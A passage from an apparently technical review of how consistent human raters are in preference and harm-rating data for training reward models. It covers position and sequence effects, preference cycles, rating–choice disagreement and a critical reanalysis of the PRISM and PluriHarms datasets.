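This would be hard to do with people, because distinguishing a rate of 62.5% from 50% with 80% power takes about 90 judgments of a single pair, and nobody would judge the same pair afresh 90 times. Yin and colleagues also note that people's preferences depend on context and change over time, so there may be no fixed preference to recover.

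A practical version would spread the judgments over many pairs. Raters would say how strongly they preferred one response, and later judge some pairs again in the same order and others in reverse. If a swap changed their choices mainly when the preference had been slight, position would mostly be deciding close calls. If they also changed "much better" choices more often after a swap than after a retest in the same order, position would be distorting real preferences. None of the swap tests on people described here did this.

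The limited evidence loosely fits tie-breaking. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, 3.7 points of the 5.1-point gap came from tasks in which annotators found one response only slightly better. This pattern would appear if annotators broke near-ties in favor of the later response, but also if the second responses really were slightly better.

### What the rater judged before

Sequence effects are harder to spot than position effects because the pair itself can look the same both times, with only the earlier items or questions changed.

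Raters may judge the same item differently because they contrast it with the items they saw before it. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) had annotators rate how subjective texts were, from 0 to 100, and asked two of them to rate 250 texts again four months later. The earlier and later ratings correlated at only 0.58 for one annotator and 0.42 for the other. In an interview, one of them suggested that this was because, after several subjective texts in a row, they felt they had started looking for signs of objectivity and so rated the next text as more objective than they otherwise would have.

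This account is plausible, but it is one person's recollection, and the researchers did not measure the effect. They had chosen most of the 250 texts because the original ratings differed widely. Some of those ratings were probably unusual for the person who gave them, and a second rating would tend to be more typical whatever came before it.

Contrast may matter less when people choose between two responses than when they rate one. If five terrible responses make the next two look better by the same amount, the choice between them should stay the same. Contrast could still change the choice if the earlier responses shared a fault, such as being too long, and made the rater more sensitive to it.

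The order of questions can change how people label tweets. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a task in which they labeled tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. When the two questions alternated, people labeled 29.6% of tweets as hate speech if that question came first and 28.2% if it came second. The effect was larger when people answered one question for all their tweets before starting on the other. They labeled 59.0% of tweets as offensive if they began with that question and 54.4% if they began with the hate speech question. In an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022), which Kern and colleagues cite, people labeled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

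Random assignment makes it fairly safe to attribute these gaps to the order of the questions. But each person saw only one version, so the gaps measure how far order moved the average, not how many people would have changed their answers. Many individual changes in opposite directions could produce a gap of only one or two points.

Preference studies often ask several questions about each pair. The annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* rated both responses on helpfulness, correctness and other qualities before they said which was better. Their preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. Part of that correlation may come from the order of the questions, since someone who has just given one response a 4 and the other a 3 may feel bound to prefer the one with the 4. Asking a random half of the annotators for their preference before the ratings would show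 how much of the correlation is due to the order.

People running annotation projects probably worry about fatigue more than any other sequence effect. Kern and colleagues suggested that it might have lowered the quality of the second block of labels. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labeled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. Agreement between the students, measured by a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The average run of identical labels also grew, from about 1.4 or 1.5 in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that the students were labeling automatically.

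The longer runs are weak evidence of fatigue. If the labels in the finished dataset were put in random order, the average run length would be about 1.6, so the later runs were only a little longer than expected by chance.

Another possible explanation for the fall in agreement is that the students increasingly labeled the same tweets at different times. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labeled a tweet within a minute of one another and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. The long gaps came mostly in the later batches, around university deadlines, so the effects of tiredness, distraction and changing standards are hard to separate. The study measured agreement between people, so it can't show whether any one student became less consistent. To test that, the researchers would have had to include the same tweets in an early batch and a late one.

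### Could distressing work change what raters prefer?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a more specific sequence effect. Some annotators read a great deal of material about abuse, violence and self-harm, and the paper suggests that the sustained strain could make them favor responses that immediately comfort and validate the user, and dislike responses that move quickly to advice. A rater might then choose differently between the same two responses at the start and end of a hard month.

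The idea that strain shifts raters toward comforting responses is so far a hypothesis. The evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderators and people who label harmful material, and the paper reports no direct evidence of such a shift in preference raters. In its illustrative example, strain affects a fifth of all judgments and raises the chance of choosing the comforting response by 15 percentage points in each, which would raise the overall preference for that response by 3 points. Nobody has measured either quantity. A shift shared by many raters would be a concern because it would not average out as random changes do.

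The most direct of the paper's five predictions is that a rater's preference for validating responses should grow as they read more distressing material. Testing this would require records that only AI companies and their contractors hold.

The other four concern the models that come out of training:

- The comforting style should be strongest when users write about trauma or loneliness, and weak on neutral questions.
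- Models trained by groups of raters who worked under different conditions should differ most on emotional questions.
- When a user is in distress, affected models should spend more of the response on validation before they redirect the user.
- When a request falls between a safety refusal and emotional support, affected models should lean toward support.

Outsiders can check these predictions by questioning public models, but the results would be weak evidence about raters, because a company might have wanted a warmer assistant or written instructions that make it sound like one. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list both possibilities.

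The direct prediction could come true even if strain had no effect, because raters who have read more distressing material have also done more work, and a company may give its experienced raters different questions. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign raters to read distressing or neutral conversations and have everyone judge the same pairs of responses before and after. The neutral group would show how often raters change their minds anyway. If strain has the proposed effect, raters who read the distressing conversations should change their minds more often, mostly toward the comforting response.

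## Cycles and other contradictions among one person's choices

Choices are transitive if a person who picks response A over B, and B over C, also picks A over C. If the person picks C over A instead, the choices form a cycle.

Choices based on a single score per response are always transitive, so they cannot form a cycle. Conversely, if a person judges every pair in a set without ties and never makes a cycle, one ranking matches all of their choices, and any scores that follow that ranking will reproduce them.

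No set of scores can match every choice in a cycle. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to a cycle of three responses predicts none of the choices. Each response has won once and lost once, so the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts even odds for every pair, even if the person would make the same three choices every time.

### Counting cycles

Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the method of paired comparisons*, introduced a count of cycles, or "circular triads", that doesn't require checking every set of three. Suppose a person compares every pair among n responses, and response i wins s_i of its comparisons. In a set of three with no cycle, exactly one response beats the other two. A response with s_i wins does this in s_i(s_i − 1)/2 sets. Adding these up gives the number of transitive sets, and the rest are cycles:

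cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s_i(s_i − 1)/2

For example, suppose five responses win 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons. There are 10 sets of three responses, of which 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 are transitive, so the other three are cycles.

The coefficient of consistence puts this count on a scale from 0 to 1:

ζ = 1 − cycles / (largest possible number of cycles)

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest possible number of three-response cycles among n responses as n(n² − 1)/24 when n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 when n is even. For five responses the maximum is 5, so the person in the example has a coefficient of 0.4.

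With five responses, someone who chose by flipping a coin would average 2.5 cycles and a consistency coefficient of 0.5, so a coefficient near 0.5 is not evidence of partial consistency. With 30 responses, the coin-flipper's average coefficient would be only about 0.09. Studies are easier to compare by the share of sets of three responses that form a cycle. The three choices within a set can come out in eight ways, of which six are rankings and two are cycles, so coin flips give 25% however many responses there are.

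### How many cycles to expect from noise

A person can make cycles even if a single score for each response describes their preferences perfectly. Suppose the Bradley–Terry formula holds and the choice probability *p* is 0.7 for both A over B and B over C. Each probability corresponds to a score gap of about 0.85. The gap between A and C is twice as large, so *p* is about 0.845 for A over C.

If the three choices are independent, the person picks A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.155 = 7.6%. The opposite cycle has probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.845, which is also 7.6%. So about 15% of sets form a cycle.

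| *p* for A over B and for B over C | *p* for A over C | Average retest agreement | Sets that form a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 0.692 | 54% | 22% |
| 0.7 | 0.845 | 63% | 15% |
| 0.8 | 0.941 | 75% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 0.988 | 87% | 2% |

A cycle rate should therefore be compared with the rate expected from retest noise. If the 68% retest agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* held for sets of three evenly spaced responses, about 12% of the sets would form cycles. But a person who was certain about 36% of sets and guessed on the other 64% would also have 68% retest agreement, and would form cycles in 16% of all sets. Measuring retest agreement and cycles on the same responses would be safer than borrowing an average from another study.

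Position effects further complicate the count of cycles. Suppose a rater always picks the response on the left. If the screen shows A and B, then B and C, then C and A, the rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is a cycle. If the last pair appears as A and C instead, the same habit produces a consistent ranking. If the left-right order of each pair were random, this rater would produce a cycle in 25% of such sets of three comparisons.

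The direction of the cycles is more informative than their number. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the two directions are always equally likely because the score gaps around the loop add up to zero. If a person picks A over B, B over C and C over A much more often than the opposite cycle, noise around a single score can't explain the difference. To detect this difference, a researcher needs either many judgments of the same three responses or many sets labeled consistently, for example with A always the most accurate.

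### A cycle with no guessing

A person who never guesses can still make cycles if they pay attention to different features in different pairs. Suppose a user asks for a message telling their landlord that the boiler has broken, and would score three drafts like this:

| Draft | Accuracy | Brevity | Tone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 4 | 18 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 8 | 17 |

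When the user compares two drafts, they judge by whichever feature differs most. They pick A over B for accuracy, B over C for brevity, and C over A for tone.

Each choice is easy to defend, and the user would make all three again on a retest. With 100% retest agreement, noise alone would produce no cycles, yet these three drafts produce one every time. If the user instead scored each draft by adding up its features, they would rank the drafts A, C, B, which contradicts two of their three choices.

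### Do people really have cyclic preferences?

A person's choices vary from one occasion to the next, so researchers define transitivity in terms of choice probabilities. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if a person picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they also pick A over C at least half the time. In the same case, strong stochastic transitivity requires the probability of picking A over C to be at least as high as the larger of the other two probabilities. If both of those are 0.7, the weak version requires at least 0.5 for A over C and the strong version at least 0.7, while the Bradley–Terry formula gives a single value, about 0.845.

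Someone with a *p* of 0.6 for A over C would pass the weak test and fail the other two. A ranking still describes which response they usually pick in each pair, but no set of scores reproduces how often they pick it. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) describes this as a preference whose cyclic component is too weak to produce a cycle. A reward model could predict this person's usual choice in all three pairs and still be wrong about how close the choices were.

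Decision researchers have argued for decades about whether people violate even the weak version. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky reported that some people did so systematically when choosing between gambles he had designed to elicit such violations. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, tested one explanation, which is that people compare options on one feature and turn to the next only if the options are nearly equal on the first. This rule, called a lexicographic semiorder, can produce cycles for much the same reason as in the boiler example. They note that Tversky's conclusion remained controversial because his statistical analysis didn't allow each participant to have a different true preference order.

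Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), argued that violating weak stochastic transitivity doesn't show that a person's preferences are intransitive. The person may have a transitive ranking at every moment, but the ranking may change. Suppose a user's ranking is A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A a third of the time, and C, A, B the rest. They prefer A to B in two of the three rankings, B to C in two, and C to A in two. Each preference has a probability of about 0.67, so weak stochastic transitivity fails.

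If this user's ranking changes at random before every choice, a third of their sets of three will form cycles, which is more than coin flips would produce. Eight out of nine of those cycles will run in the same direction. So even a surplus of cycles in one direction doesn't prove that the user ever held a cyclic preference.

But changing rankings can't explain every cycle. In any ranking, at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" are true, so if every choice follows some ranking, their probabilities can't add up to more than 2. They add up to 2 for the user with three rankings, but to 3 for the user choosing between boiler messages. Regenwetter and colleagues compared choices with mixtures of rankings and found that data from many of the available studies designed to produce cycles were consistent with transitive preferences.

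Birnbaum criticized their method in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011), pointing out that it assumes people draw a ranking at random for each choice. He contrasted it with another way of analyzing the same kind of data, which allows people to have true preferences but make errors when they respond, and uses repeated choices to estimate how often those errors occur.

Attempts to repeat Tversky's experiment have produced conflicting results. *Risky decision making* (2016) reports that recent studies did not reproduce his pattern. But Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of his lottery task and found that many individuals predictably violated weak stochastic transitivity. These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because a person who switches between rankings can also violate weak stochastic transitivity.

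The distinction hardly matters for a reward model, because a Bradley–Terry model would give A, B and C equal scores for both the user with three rankings and the user with a fixed cycle. A more important limitation is that these experiments used gambles designed to provoke cycles, so we can't tell from them how often someone's choices would form a cycle when comparing ordinary chatbot responses.

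### Whose cycles have researchers counted?

A limited search found no measurements of how often one person's choices between language model responses form cycles. The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* couldn't have measured this, because participants saw only two responses to each question.

Koo and colleagues may already have suitable data for measuring cycles. Their workers each judged 15 randomly chosen pairs of answers to one question. With around 15 models, each worker would have compared about one set of three models in all three pairings, for roughly 80 sets in total. That is probably enough to distinguish a cycle rate of 12% from one of 25%. Workers also judged each of their pairs in both orders, so the data would allow a rough estimate of how many cycles to expect from noise and position effects.

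Most published counts of cycles are for AI judges. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) had three models compare long answers to questions. The cycle rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Each verdict was the majority of three runs, which should have removed some of the noise.

The 15.3% isn't comparable to the rate for a person with a *p* of 0.7 in neighboring pairs, although the two happen to match. Jahan and colleagues classed some sets as untestable because one response had already won both of its comparisons, so the remaining choice could not create a cycle. If they left those sets out of the total, coin flips would produce a rate well above 25% on their measure.

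The human preferences in the same dataset can't provide a comparison either. Most come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where one comment counts as preferred to another if it was posted later but got a higher score. Because these preferences follow from numerical scores, they can't form cycles, whatever the individual voters thought.

*Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports much higher figures. When GPT-4o compared ten responses to each problem, its choices contained at least one cycle for 64% of programming problems and 38% of math problems. A problem counts if even one of its 120 possible sets of three responses forms a cycle, so the 64% could occur with as few as 0.5% of sets being cyclic.

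An AI judge that makes few cycles won't necessarily give the same answers when asked again. Pokharel and colleagues had three small models decide which of two people should get housing or emergency care first. Llama made the fewest cycles on all four datasets. Qwen made the most cycles on three of them, but its rankings were the most repeatable on all four. The same could be true of people, since a rater who picked a new ranking at random each day would make no cycles within a day but would do badly on a retest on another day.

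Repeated questioning can show whether noise explains the cycles in an AI model's choices. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven models on choices about jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They repeated every pair in both orders and with four wordings. In nearly every case, the violations of strong stochastic transitivity were larger than noise around a single ranking could explain, and a mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better. A smaller version of this test, using a few sets of three items, would be feasible with people.

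Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward model can represent majority preferences only if majority votes contain no cycles. They assume that each individual has a strict ranking, so their result covers cycles in group preferences but not in one person's choices.

Other cycles are artificial. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, built four test sets from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses that an AI model had rated on several criteria. They looked for sets of three responses in which A beat B on one criterion, such as honesty, B beat C on another, such as helpfulness, and C beat A when the criterion changed again. Each test set has 216 to 363 of these items, which follow the same pattern as the boiler example. The test sets show that responses can have the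 mix of strengths that makes a cycle possible, but no person made these choices.

The researchers needed cycles to test a reward model that could represent them. Their model gives each response a list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest case, the list has two numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow on a flat surface. Which of two responses wins depends on whether the shorter turn from the first arrow to the second is clockwise or counterclockwise. Three responses whose arrows are evenly spaced around a circle can therefore beat one another in a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors.

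This model predicted 100% of the choices in the artificial tests, while Bradley–Terry models predicted between 50% and 63%. A model that gives each response a single score can predict at most two of the three choices in a complete cycle. The new model also beat Bradley–Terry models on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, by 7.4 points when built on a small language model and by 1.3 points when built on a larger one. These gains aren't good evidence that people's preferences are cyclic, since giving a model more numbers could help for other reasons.

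### When ratings and choices disagree

Ratings can't form cycles, because they are numbers. A person whose choices form a cycle must therefore contradict their own ratings on at least one of the three pairs. Ratings and choices can also disagree without a cycle, as when someone rates A higher than B but picks B when the two appear side by side.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) reported in *Peering Through Preferences* that ratings of single responses disagreed with choices between two responses about 60% of the time. They used 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca, an early open language model. Crowdworkers either rated each response on its own from 1 to 7, or saw both and picked one or called them equal. The researchers combined three workers' answers in each format and checked whether the higher-rated response was also the chosen one.

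Ratings and choices gave the same result for 40.6% of pairs. Only 14.2% were reversals, in which one response had the higher rating but the other was chosen. In the remaining 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. When both formats produced a winner, they agreed about two-thirds of the time.

More importantly, 13 people gave the ratings and 13 others made the choices. The study therefore doesn't measure within-rater inconsistency, and much of the conflict may be ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues also compared one worker's choices with the majority choice of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. Agreement was 62.7%, nearly the same as the agreement between ratings and choices when scored the same way (about 63%).

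The difference between rating and choosing may still have had some effect, since combining three people's answers should reduce noise, and two combined answers should agree more often than these did. But another of the paper's results also suggests that this difference was not the main cause. When workers rated both responses side by side, those ratings conflicted with the separate ratings for 58% of pairs.

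Whether people rate responses or choose between them might also affect which system looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on an AI judge's ratings and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses. When people evaluated the results by choosing, the choice-trained version improved on plain Alpaca by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained version by 5.3. When people gave ratings, the choice-trained version improved by 4.3 points and the rating-trained version by 5.0. With 553 test questions, the 0.7-point difference under ratings is far too small to show that the order reversed, and the 5.9-point difference under choices is borderline.

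Better data on individuals probably exist. For *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model from Cohere, annotators scored two responses from 1 to 5 and then said which they preferred. The annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* also gave both kinds of judgment. Counting how often each annotator preferred the response they had scored lower would directly measure that person's contradiction rate. In both cases, though, annotators gave the scores first, which may have swayed their choices, so the rate would probably be too low.

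A fairer test would have the same people rate the responses on one day, choose between them on another, and then repeat each task. Without the repeats, noise could again be mistaken for a real contradiction between the formats. Someone who favors response A 80% of the time in both formats would contradict themselves between formats about as often as when repeating the same one.

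## Repeated ratings found in existing datasets

Planned retests are rare, but large rating datasets sometimes contain repeats by accident. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two published datasets for identical or very similar items that the same person had scored, and applied their inconsistency threshold of 15 points out of 100.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had people around the world chat with 21 language models and score the responses. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people score 150 requests to an AI from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible). These participants saw no responses, so their scores are judgments of harm, not preference.

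To find similar items, Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model that turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. In PRISM, they required a similarity of at least 0.90, where 1 means identical. In PluriHarms, nobody scored the same request twice, so they lowered the threshold to 0.70.

| Dataset | Similar pairs scored by one person | Pairs at least 15 points apart | Median rater's own rate |
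|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

In the most striking case, a PRISM participant wrote "Hello", received "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and gave the same exchange scores of 10, 50 and 100.

A gap of 15 points doesn't always matter, since someone who scores a response 95 and later 78 liked it both times. The bigger problem is that neither dataset was designed as a retest, and many of the gaps have explanations other than a change of mind.

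### How PRISM participants gave their scores

At the start of each PRISM conversation, up to four models answered the participant's message. The participant saw the responses together and rated each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-scoring model continued the conversation, and from then on the participant rated two of its responses to every message.

A response's score could therefore depend on the other responses shown with it. A participant might give a greeting 100 beside three garbled responses and 50 beside three friendlier ones, even if their preferences had not changed. Ghafouri and colleagues do not report which other responses appeared with the ones they compared.

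Some PRISM scores may not be judgments. An unusually large number are exactly 50, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues attribute to participants not moving the slider. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print include a 50. One is the "Hello" exchange, though its remaining scores of 10 and 100 are still badly inconsistent.

Participants may also have given some of the repeated ratings at the same moment, to identical responses shown side by side. They rarely sent the same message twice. Of the 27,172 messages in PRISM, 26,673 are different, so at most 499 repeat an earlier message by anyone. But after the opening turn, both responses came from one model, which could produce the same text twice. In one example, a participant thanked the model for its advice and rated two identical replies about investing money 100 and 50. The replies probably appeared side by side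 and the participant moved only one slider, since the same person is unlikely to have sent the same thank-you message in two conversations and received the same reply word for word.

This can't fully explain the "Hello" case, because that exchange has three scores and a later turn had only two responses. The published data include the conversation and turn for every score, so anyone could check how many of the repeats came from separate occasions.

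### Why the typical PRISM rater looks so inconsistent

The median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs, much higher than the 19.9% rate for all pairs together. This difference could arise if a few very consistent raters supplied most of the pairs, but the paper's appendix suggests a different explanation.

When the researchers checked whether their results depended on the similarity threshold, they found 43,933 pairs at 0.90, about 64 times the 683 in their main result. Of these, 54.9% had a gap of at least 15 points. The median of 56.4% seems to come from this larger set, as does the average gap of 23.7 points that they report alongside the 683 pairs. For the smaller set to have that average, its 136 inconsistent pairs would need an average gap of more than 60 points, but the 44 that the researchers examined closely averaged only 35.

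Participants repeated at most 499 messages, which can't account for most of the 43,933 pairs. Most are probably pairs of different responses to the same message. By a rough count, the opening turns alone contain about 42,000 pairs of responses that a participant saw together. If the larger set is made up of such pairs, a participant who rated a good response 80 and a poor one 40 counts as inconsistent for having a preference. The 56.4% would then measure how often people tell responses apart and would not be evidence that they contradict themselves.

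The smaller set may have a milder version of this problem. The participant's message was identical in 135 of its 136 inconsistent pairs, but the response was also identical in only 65. In the others, the responses differed at least slightly, and the participant may have had a reason to prefer one. So the 19.9% does not measure only within-rater inconsistency either.

### Sorting 44 contradictions into four classes

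Requiring the same message, the same response and the same model left 44 inconsistent pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them into four classes:

- **Non-attitude (25 pairs).** The person has no preference and gives a score only because the task asks for one. The researchers put the "Hello" scores here.
- **Constructed preference (14 pairs).** The person forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out. One participant gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem balanced on one reading and evasive on another.
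- **Measurement artifact (4 pairs).** The person misreads the response or misunderstands the task. One gave 47 and 1 to a response that merely repeated the question.
- **Genuine preference (1 pair).** The person has a real view that hasn't settled. The single example is a response agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, which got 63 and 85.

The researchers first coded each pair on five features: the type of content, the quality of the response, the pattern of the scores, whether there were several conflicting ways to judge the response, and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it. They then assigned each pair to a class by overall judgment, without a fixed formula.

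Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 pairs with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 pairs involving opinions, values or writing tasks. They had used the type of content and the plausibility of a preference to choose the class, so much of the association was built in, though they take it as evidence that the classes are meaningful. The scores themselves barely distinguish the two main classes, with an average gap of 36.5 points for non-attitudes and 33.1 for constructed preferences.

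The classes are a useful list of things that can go wrong, but they are much less useful for explaining a particular person's scores, because the researchers inferred that person's state of mind from the text being scored. Asking participants why they gave each score would have been more direct.

The 44 pairs also can't be used to calculate how often people contradict themselves on identical responses. The researchers selected them because the scores were far apart, so 57% is the share of non-attitudes among contradictions, not among all ratings. Calculating the rate would also require the number of identical responses that got similar scores, which the paper doesn't give. Someone with no opinion who left every slider at 50 would look perfectly consistent and never enter the sample. A few people may also account for a disproportionate share of the pairs. For example, the three "Hello" scores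 make three pairs, all with gaps large enough to count.

### Similar requests in PluriHarms

PluriHarms avoids some of these problems because each participant scored single requests in random order, but its 673 comparisons come from only seven pairs of requests, each scored by 90 to 100 people.

Similar requests were also not meant to be interchangeable, because they could differ in harm. Li, Mire and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original request, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two of them.

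Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the seven pairs differed in harm. In one pair, for example, one request is for a description of children tormenting a stray cat, and the other is for days of abuse with injuries. For these four pairs, they treated a gap of more than 15 points in the expected direction as the right answer, and 106 comparisons had such a gap. Yet their headline figure of 240 inconsistent comparisons includes all 106, because it covers every gap of at least 15 points. Without them, the rate falls from 35.7% to at most 20%.

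Score gaps in the wrong direction are better evidence of inconsistency. In 31 of 392 comparisons (7.9%), people scored the request that should have been worse at more than 15 points below the other. One person gave the milder cat request 100 and the more graphic one 6.

The researchers considered the other three pairs equivalent apart from their wording. On these, 47 of 281 comparisons (16.7%) had gaps of more than 30 points, but the rate varied a lot between pairs.

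| Request, in two wordings | Average scores | Gap of more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to reverse-engineer an app to find security flaws | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

The reactor pair produced the largest gap, with one person scoring the two versions 100 and 0. But the average score also dropped by 15 points, which suggests that many participants saw a real difference. The first version asks how to increase reactivity quickly while ignoring alarms, and the second asks how to maximize power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. The second could sound more like a question from a reckless engineer than from a saboteur. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and it is debatable whether this pair was.

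The app pair is more convincing. Its two averages are almost the same, so the large gaps must have gone in both directions and roughly canceled out. But nobody scored the same wording twice, so there is no way to tell how many of these people would have changed their score anyway.

The team also gave reworded requests to 15 new participants, and two of them (about 13%) changed a score by 15 points or more. The team reports an average shift of 17.7 points, which is hard to reconcile with so few people making changes that large.

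### Do more consistent raters judge more harshly?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency doesn't average out over many raters, as random inconsistency mostly would, because the more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and their average harm score was −0.65.

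This analysis measured inconsistency differently, without repeated or near-identical items. Three language models sorted the requests into themes, such as child harm or privacy. For each rater and theme, the researchers calculated how widely the rater's scores varied across the theme's requests. They then divided this by the variation expected in a random set of the same rater's scores, and treated a high ratio as a sign of inconsistency.

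Suppose five requests about one theme run from mild to severe. A strict rater scores them 90, 92, 95, 98 and 100, and a more lenient rater scores them 20, 40, 55, 75 and 95. Both put the requests in the same order, but the standard deviation of the lenient rater's scores is about seven times as large. Dividing each standard deviation by that rater's usual variation may not remove the difference, because a strict rater who also gives low scores to harmless requests will have a large usual variation and so an even lower ratio.

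So the measure can make people look less consistent when they distinguish between mild and severe requests, and the dataset was designed to contain both. Strict raters would then look more consistent because their scores bunch near the top of the scale. In the team's statistical model, differences between themes accounted for about half of the unexplained variation in the ratio, and differences between raters for about a tenth.

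The researchers then tested whether inconsistent raters affect majority decisions. They repeatedly drew five raters and labeled a request harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. According to the paper's abstract, filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped 18.6% of labels. But according to the appendix, 17 of 150 labels (11.3%) flipped when the five came only from the more consistent half of raters, and 11 flipped when they came only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% appears to come from adding the two counts, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%.

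Some labels would flip no matter which raters were removed, especially because PluriHarms has many borderline requests. The paper does not compare its filtering with removing half the raters at random. Keeping the half with higher scores would also push borderline requests toward "harmful", even if those raters were no more reliable. The result shows that the choice of raters can change a label, but it is poor evidence that inconsistency itself biases judgments, and it doesn't concern preferences between responses. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

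### Could the raters simply have been careless?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against the simpler explanation that raters weren't paying attention. They report that the inconsistencies persist among raters who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear items, and depend on wording and content.

*Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026), which reuses the PluriHarms data, reports that eight of the original 108 participants failed the checks and were left out of the published dataset. The remaining 100 all passed, but passing a few checks doesn't mean that each of them read all 150 requests carefully.

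The Goldman Sachs pair roughly indicates how common slips were. Both versions ask for harmless public information, so a gap of more than 30 points is probably a mistake. Such gaps occurred for 5% of people. If slips were equally common on the other two pairs, they would explain less than a quarter of the large gaps there. People may have read the technical requests less carefully, but they could also answer "Unsure", and most of the missing comparisons are on those two pairs. Carelessness alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the PluriHarms results.

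The reply is less convincing for PRISM. Many of the contradictions came from generic content, such as greetings and thank-yous, which a person in a hurry is likely to score carelessly. The researchers attributed four of the 44 pairs to misreading or confusion, and unmoved sliders could account for more.

### Scores and rankings by the same people

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to PRISM, includes a more deliberate check. It brought back 530 of the original participants, who chatted with four models at once, then ranked the four conversations and scored each from 0 to 100. Unlike Bansal and colleagues' study, it compared the same person's rankings and scores.

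The model a participant scored highest was also first in their ranking 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Over the whole ranking, Kendall's correlation between scores and rankings was 0.57, so the two put about 78% of pairs of models in the same order, ignoring ties.

The 68.8% is close to the 68.0% retest agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, but the two aren't comparable. Picking the same favorite twice is harder from four responses than from two, but these participants gave both judgments in one sitting and could remember the first when they gave the second. Even though the conversations hadn't changed, they contradicted themselves about their favorite in almost a third of trials. Some of these contradictions may have been ties in the scores.

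## The highest score attainable against one person's judgments

If a person sometimes changes their answer, no system can predict every choice they make, however accurately it models their preferences. For example, if they pick response A over response B 80% of the time, the best strategy is to predict A every time, and that prediction will be wrong one time in five.

The ceiling is the score of a perfect predictor, one that knows the choice probability *p* for this person on every pair but can't foresee which way the person will waver on a given occasion. On a single pair, it is right with probability max(p, 1 − p), the larger of the two choice probabilities. Over a whole set of pairs the ceiling is

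C = E[max(p, 1 − p)]

where E[ ] means the average over the pairs. Researchers can't observe *p*, but a retest gives them a related average:

a = E[p² + (1 − p)²]

### From retest agreement to a ceiling

To compare the two averages, let *d* be the gap between the larger and the smaller choice probability. It is 0 for a coin flip, 0.6 when *p* is 0.8 or 0.2, and 1 for a certain choice. Then

C = (1 + E[d]) / 2

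a = (1 + E[d²]) / 2

Since *d* lies between 0 and 1, squaring it never makes it larger, so *a* can't exceed C. The square of an average also never exceeds the average of the squares, so E[d] is at most the square root of E[d²], which is √(2a − 1). Together these give

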